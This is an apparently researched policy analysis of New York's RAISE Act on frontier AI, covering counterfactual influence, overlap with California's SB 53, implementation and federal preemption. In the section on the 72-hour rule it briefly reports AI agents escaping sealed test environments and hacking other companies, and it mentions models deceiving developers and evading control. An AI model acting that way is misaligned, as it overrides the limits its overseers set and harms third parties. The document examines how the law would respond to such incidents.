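Without the advocates, Bores would still have had SB 1047 to adapt and Hochul would still have had SB 53 to copy. The groups have no documented part in either the June text or the December negotiations, so the final law would have been close to the one New York has if the bill had passed in June 2025, as it probably would have.

If the bill had stalled, Bores would have brought it back in January 2026, after Newsom signed SB 53. He would probably have begun with California's text and tried to add his own deadline and some stricter wording. Hochul would have had less to cut. A law signed in December 2026 would have looked much like the real one and could have taken effect only a few months after it.

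The delay might even have helped Bores. In 2026, advocates in Illinois won audit requirements that advocates in New York had lost a year earlier, and by then OpenAI had changed its position. But Illinois had active safety groups, and without such groups Bores would have had less help arguing for audits.

The main reason for doubt is that Bores consults outside groups. He and Gonzalez worked with Common Sense Media on the chatbot bill, and it would be odd if he had drafted the RAISE Act without asking any safety organisation for comments. He could have received important clauses that way without mentioning it. Marked-up drafts from Encode or a similar group, especially on the June provision about models evading control, would show that the groups shaped the June bill. They would not change the judgement about the final law much, because Hochul's rewrite removed most of what such edits could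 have added. Evidence that the groups persuaded Assembly leaders to put the bill on the calendar would matter more.

### Without a safety movement in either state

Without the two California bills, Hochul would have had nothing to copy, and Illinois, Connecticut and Massachusetts would have had no model. New York's legislators wrote Vanel's bill and seven measures on familiar harms, which are the best evidence of what they would have written on their own.

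Vanel's bill would not have passed in anything like its original form. Broad AI laws tend to be scaled back, as Colorado's was. Its 2024 act placed duties on developers and users of high-risk systems, but the legislature delayed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a law about notices before it had taken effect. A licensing system covering hospitals, banks and carmakers would have met at least as much resistance in New York.

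Bores might still have introduced a bill, most likely one on disclosure about testing in general. Without an AI safety movement to press for it or a California law to reassure the companies, it would have had a poor chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. New York would therefore most likely have had strict rules on chatbots and children, but none aimed specifically at catastrophic risks from frontier models.

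Even without the people who wrote the RAISE Act, a legislator could plausibly have turned AI companies' safety policies into a legal duty within five or ten years. Concern about catastrophic AI risk extended beyond a few organisations in two states. Famous scientists had been warning about it, and the companies had already published their policies. But enacting such a duty in New York by the end of 2026 would have required one legislator to do alone what took California two bills, a veto and an expert panel.

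### Whether the events of 2026 would have produced a law anyway

Another objection is that AI became so alarming in 2026 that New York would have acted no matter who was in the legislature. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, Didech said the country had already seen "the first AI-inspired mass shooting" and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release to the public because it could be used as a cyberweapon. A law passed in response to such events might also have been stricter than the one Hochul negotiated with the industry in December 2025. Illinois's audit requirement, enacted seven months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, gives this argument substantial support.

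Without Bores, each new incident would have given a New York legislator another reason to copy SB 53, and Illinois's example would have made a version with audits politically acceptable. This is the main reason to expect that New York would still have had a frontier law by the end of 2027. Bores's early action may have had a drawback, since a legislature that has just passed a law on a subject tends to move on. But New York can still catch up. Its new office can demand more information from developers, though it probably can't create an audit system without new legislation. Gounardes has said that he will try again on stolen model weights.

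The objection is much weaker in the no-movement case. Didech's examples explain why Illinois's legislators voted for a frontier bill, but the bill's contents came from California and New York. When alarm about AI has led to laws not modeled on those states' frontier bills, most have been about chatbots. Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, at least a dozen of which became law. Some are severe. Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, and its courts can order a company to shut down or retrain the model. So a legislature can fear AI and regulate it very strictly without addressing bioweapons or loss of control.

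New York's regular session ends in June, so events in the second half of 2026, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, could hardly have led to a law before 2027. By then Congress might have blocked state AI laws, leaving New York unable to respond even to a disaster. Two attempts to do so failed in 2025, but the White House published its own proposals in March 2026, and a Republican and a Democrat in the House have since circulated a draft federal AI law. Phillips-Robins and Singer think an act of Congress is the most likely way for New York's rules to be overridden.

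None of the seven states in the comparison offers the strongest evidence that alarm alone is enough to produce a frontier law. That evidence would be a law covering mass-casualty risks in a state with no connection to California's text or the groups behind it. The law's drafters would also have to have started from something else, such as rules on cybersecurity or dangerous chemicals.

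## How much the Act adds to what developers already had to do

New York's law adds little for a large developer that already complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's rules. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents, requires some paperwork, charges developers a share of the regulator's costs, and lets the regulator ask for more information later. That last power could matter more than everything else New York added, but the office that holds it is new and small, and Congress may limit what it can do.

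### Duties that New York repeats

California's SB 53 already imposes the RAISE Act's main duties on large developers. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and regularly summarize the risks from internal use.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. Most large developers have chosen to meet these duties through the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework much like the American ones and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

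A company can reuse most of its documents. New York will accept the "system card" for a new model as the transparency report if it contains the required information, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's, if a suitable one exists.

The repeated duties still have some value because New York's attorney general can sue a company that California's officials leave alone, and because a federal court ruling against SB 53 in California would not automatically end New York's law. But the threat of a first fine is modest, because $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company that could face it.

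### What New York adds

| New York's addition | Nearest existing duty | Likely effect on a large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report an incident within 72 hours of reasonable belief | 15 days in California; 2 to 15 days under the EU code, depending on the harm | Faster internal decisions and earlier reports |
| DFS office can require more reports | No general power in California | None so far, possibly large later |
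| Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | None in SB 53 | Paperwork |
| Share of the office's costs | None in SB 53 | An extra expense |

The 72-hour rule is the only addition that already gives companies a reason to change how they work. California's 15-day deadline leaves time for investigators to finish before lawyers decide whether to report, but in New York someone must be able to make that decision over a weekend. DWT advises developers to set up a process for distinguishing technical bugs from critical safety incidents within the deadline. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, suggests recording when staff learned each relevant fact, naming backup personnel and rehearsing with a simulated incident.

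The EU code already requires some incidents to be reported this quickly. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, even if they only suspect that their model was responsible. The code counts the theft of model weights as a serious breach even if nobody is hurt. A signatory may therefore have to report stolen weights to the EU within days, but would not have to tell New York officials until someone was injured.

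The bigger weakness of the 72-hour rule is that it will rarely apply. In 2026, several developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If a break-in like these injured nobody, a developer would have to report it only if it fell under the clause on models that deceive their developers, and lawyers could argue for weeks about whether it met the conditions. The June 2025 bill would have been much more likely to cover such a case.

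The disclosure statement has little to do with safety practice. A large developer must list its owners, business names, offices and three points of contact, so officials will know whom to call in an emergency. DFS will publish the list of companies that have filed, without the contact details.

The fees are probably small. Nobody has published the office's budget, but if the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies split that equally, each would pay $500,000. The fees matter because they keep the office from depending entirely on the legislature for money.

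Of the Act's additions, the power to make rules is the hardest to value. The office could plausibly use it to ask for reports of stolen weights or escapes from test environments before anyone is hurt. A developer might argue in court that the legislature deliberately left those events out of its definition of an incident. The office probably couldn't order a company to hold back a model, because the legislature removed that duty from the law.

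### Implementation by the end of 2026

The DFS office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that members of the public will also be able to report suspected incidents. A spokeswoman would not say how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

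In guidance, DFS also asks for summaries of internal-use risks within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, which means 30 April for the first quarter of 2027. The National Law Review guide recommends confirming which period the first summary must cover, and a company can still negotiate a different schedule. By early December there was no sign that DFS had used its power to add reporting duties.

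Attorney General Letitia James has created a separate team to enforce the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit on 17 November and chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit was still recruiting lawyers at the end of the month and appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted only to AI. The unit will also enforce New York's laws on chatbots and synthetic performers, so it will have to divide its time between those laws and the RAISE Act.

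Neither team has shown that it can judge a frontier company's safety work. Phillips-Robins and Singer pointed out in February that neither New York's law nor SB 53 contains a method for analysing incident reports or summaries of internal risks. A company could submit a confident summary every quarter and get no response.

A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre, which will also do other research, is funded by a $30 million gift from donors led by the alumnus Tom Secunda and $25 million from the state, according to the state university system (SUNY, 2026). To find much, its reviewers will need access to more than the public versions of the frameworks.

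There is little public evidence of how developers are preparing. The largest ones already publish frameworks for California, so they mainly still have to register, adapt their incident procedures to a 72-hour deadline, and check that their frameworks describe each subject "in detail". DFS's list of filers will show in January which companies have registered.

At the September announcement, Hochul also suggested going further, saying the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Bores had left a kill-switch requirement out of his own bill. DIGIT's power to ask for reports is unlikely to let it require one, so Hochul would probably need the legislature to pass another bill.

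### Threats to the law's survival

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But the order could not cancel a state law by itself. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued this at every stage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would override state ones, but Phillips-Robins and Singer think the commission probably lacks the authority to impose one.

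The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's act on high-risk AI systems, which the legislature replaced in May before any court had ruled. The department's suit is hard to reconcile with the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026), which reported in June that the White House had given no indication of suing a state over an AI law. The article also found no sign that the administration had withheld money.

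The Colorado case shows that a lawsuit can help change a law without winning. But New York is a less likely target. Its law is close to SB 53, which the industry has come to tolerate, and the final version of the order no longer names SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law.

As of early December, no one is known to have sued over the RAISE Act. A trade group might argue that making companies publish safety information violates their freedom of speech, as retailers have argued against New York's pricing law. Matt Schruers, president of the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, has warned that a restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". But suing over an annual safety plan would be awkward for OpenAI or Anthropic, since both supported Illinois's stricter law.

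In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. Even if it did, the policy would have little effect in New York, because there are no federal incident-reporting rules for frontier models that the Act could conflict with.

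Congress can override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill with a narrower ban. The bill would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would have suspended most of the RAISE Act. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

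The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, has gentler wording. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If "new" means obligations that a state adopts after the federal law passes, the RAISE Act's existing duties would survive and DIGIT's future rules would not. New York would then keep the parts that repeat SB 53 and lose most of the power that sets its law apart.

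The November elections made this outcome less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that changes the bill to "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. She has not released the full text, and it is unclear who would decide whether a state law was stricter. Under a floor, New York's 72-hour deadline would probably survive unless the federal deadline was shorter.

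Schruers wants a consistent national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports his association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption. The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law, so it does not measure the cost of reporting an incident twelve days sooner.

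A law that overrides the RAISE Act with weaker rules seems unlikely while Democrats control Congress. A federal minimum standard could also fail, because Trump could veto it and the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. The chance that Congress ends the Act's main duties for developers before the end of 2028 is perhaps one in ten. Republicans could win back a chamber of Congress after that, and a major AI disaster could change either party's view.

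### A worked estimate

Three items in the final law go into the formula for counterfactual influence: a statute in the style of SB 53, the 72-hour rule and the DFS office. With the speed-up included, the formula for each item is:

influence = (1 − p) × v × t + p × v × d

Here p is the chance of having the item anyway by the end of 2027, and d is the delay in years if it would have come later. As before, v is the value per year and t is the number of years.

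These inputs are all judgements, because nobody has measured them. Scores are relative to one year of SB 53's duties, which counts as 100 points for what it adds beyond the EU's rules and companies' voluntary policies. Repeating those duties in New York is worth 5 points a year, since California already imposes them. The 72-hour rule is worth 3 because the events it covers should be rare, and the office is worth 10, mostly for rules it might make. All three last five years, from 2027 to 2031.

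In the no-Bores case, the delay is half a year, a rough average over the likely signing dates. The chance that New York would have copied SB 53 anyway is 60 to 80 per cent. The chance of a 72-hour deadline is 5 to 20 per cent, since California's 15 days would have been the obvious choice. The office is harder to judge. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes it as part of Hochul's plans to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws, which suggests that she wanted it for more than the RAISE Act. But she could have created such an office without giving it power over frontier developers, so the chance of an office with that power is 30 to 60 per cent.

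Without the AI safety movement, SB 53 would not exist either, so the first item is worth the full 100 points a year. For that item, p is the chance that some state would have imposed the same duties by the end of 2027, estimated at 10 to 30 per cent. The delay is one year. The other two items depend on a frontier law existing, so p is lower for them.

| Case | Item | v | p | Influence at low p | Influence at high p |
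|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Bores | SB 53-style statute | 5 | 0.6–0.8 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| No-Bores | 72-hour rule | 3 | 0.05–0.2 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| No-Bores | DFS office | 10 | 0.3–0.6 | 36.5 | 23.0 |
| No-Bores | Total | | | 62.3 | 42.3 |
| No-movement | SB 53-style duties | 100 | 0.1–0.3 | 460.0 | 380.0 |
| No-movement | 72-hour rule | 3 | 0.02–0.1 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| No-movement | DFS office | 10 | 0.05–0.15 | 48.0 | 44.0 |
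| No-movement | Total | | | 522.8 | 437.8 |

For example, if the office had a 30 per cent chance of existing without Bores, his influence on it would be 36.5 points, with 35 for its existence (0.7 × 10 × 5) and 1.5 for speed (0.3 × 10 × 0.5).

Bores's influence is 42 to 62 points, equivalent to about five to seven and a half months of SB 53's duties. The movement's influence is roughly nine times as large, but most of it comes from California, which imposed the duties first. New York's 72-hour rule and office account for only about 60 points of that total. The scale does not measure how much risk SB 53 removes. If published frameworks barely affect what companies do, all of these numbers are shares of a small effect.

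The next table starts from the middle of the no-Bores range, 52 points, and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Range tried | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the DFS office | 2 to 30 points a year | 29 to 112 |
| Years the items last | 2 to 8 | 23 to 81 |
| Value of the 72-hour rule | 1 to 10 points a year | 43 to 83 |
| Value of a second SB 53 | 2 to 15 points a year | 47 to 71 |
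| Chance of having the office anyway | 0.3 to 0.6 | 59 to 46 |

The estimate of Bores's influence depends most on the value of the DFS office, DIGIT. If DIGIT only files the reports it receives, his influence was small, however likely a replacement bill was. If it makes companies report stolen weights and escaped agents early, and other states follow, his influence could be more than twice the middle estimate. New York's actions in 2027 and 2028 will therefore be better evidence of his influence than further research into what happened in Albany in 2025.

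In the no-movement case, the total depends most on the number of years. It is 205 points for two years and 756 for eight. The chance that a law would have passed without the movement matters less. If there was a 60 per cent chance that the frightening events of 2026 would have led some state to pass a frontier law anyway, the total would still be about 320.

### Effects outside New York

The table leaves out New York's influence on other governments, which could be larger than any of its direct effects.

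New York may have helped make SB 53 the national pattern. Two large states with nearly the same rules look more like a standard than one state does, and Phillips-Robins and Singer thought this convergence mattered more than the differences between the texts. Illinois then borrowed from both laws. In 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, withdrew his bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers, but he plans to bring it back (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

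There is also good reason to doubt that New York was essential to the spread of SB 53's approach. The Massachusetts bill copies SB 53 directly, and without New York, Illinois could have become the second state to adopt the approach a few months later. New York probably sped up the spread by months, and it is the most likely source of the 72-hour deadline wherever that deadline appears. It also made state laws a little less uniform, and Wiley's lawyers called its law "another unique state standard".

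The Act could make Congress either more or less likely to override state laws with a single federal rule. Each additional state law gives companies another reason to ask for one. When Hochul promoted the Act in September, a White House official answered Spangler with a complaint about "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". But New York's decision to copy California weakened that complaint for frontier models. Schruers's examples at a panel on 1 December were conflicting rules on age verification and privacy, which have nothing to do with the RAISE Act.

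The timing also suggests a small effect. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote came less than three weeks after the Act passed the legislature, when few senators could have heard of it, and Trump signed his order before Hochul signed the bill. The best evidence of New York's influence is that the FRONTIER Act would regulate the same companies on the same subjects, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, though its drafters could have taken all of that from California. Wiener has since won a seat in Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists transparency rules, whistleblower protections and independently verified safety standards among his plans there.

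New York's regulator may have a less visible national influence through the safety reports it receives. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that states could securely share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. States without a frontier AI law would then have some access to what New York learns, which is an advantage of putting the office inside the Department of Financial Services. This depends on New York choosing to share the reports and on other states having people who can understand them.

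The rewrite also deprived other states of a stricter law to copy. If Hochul had signed the June bill unchanged, legislators elsewhere could have pointed to a working law that included a deployment ban and required early warning of stolen weights. Instead, the strictest frontier bill to pass a legislature after SB 1047 became a close copy of SB 53. No state has enacted a deployment ban, and a cautious sponsor could reasonably conclude that one will not get past a governor.

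It is doubtful that the June text would have become that model, however, since Hochul might have vetoed it. The text is also still public, and Michigan's bill is closer to it than to SB 53. Stricter ideas have returned in Washington, prompted more by the alarming events of 2026 than by the June bill, which New York rewrote the year before. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a Democrat and a Republican have proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems.
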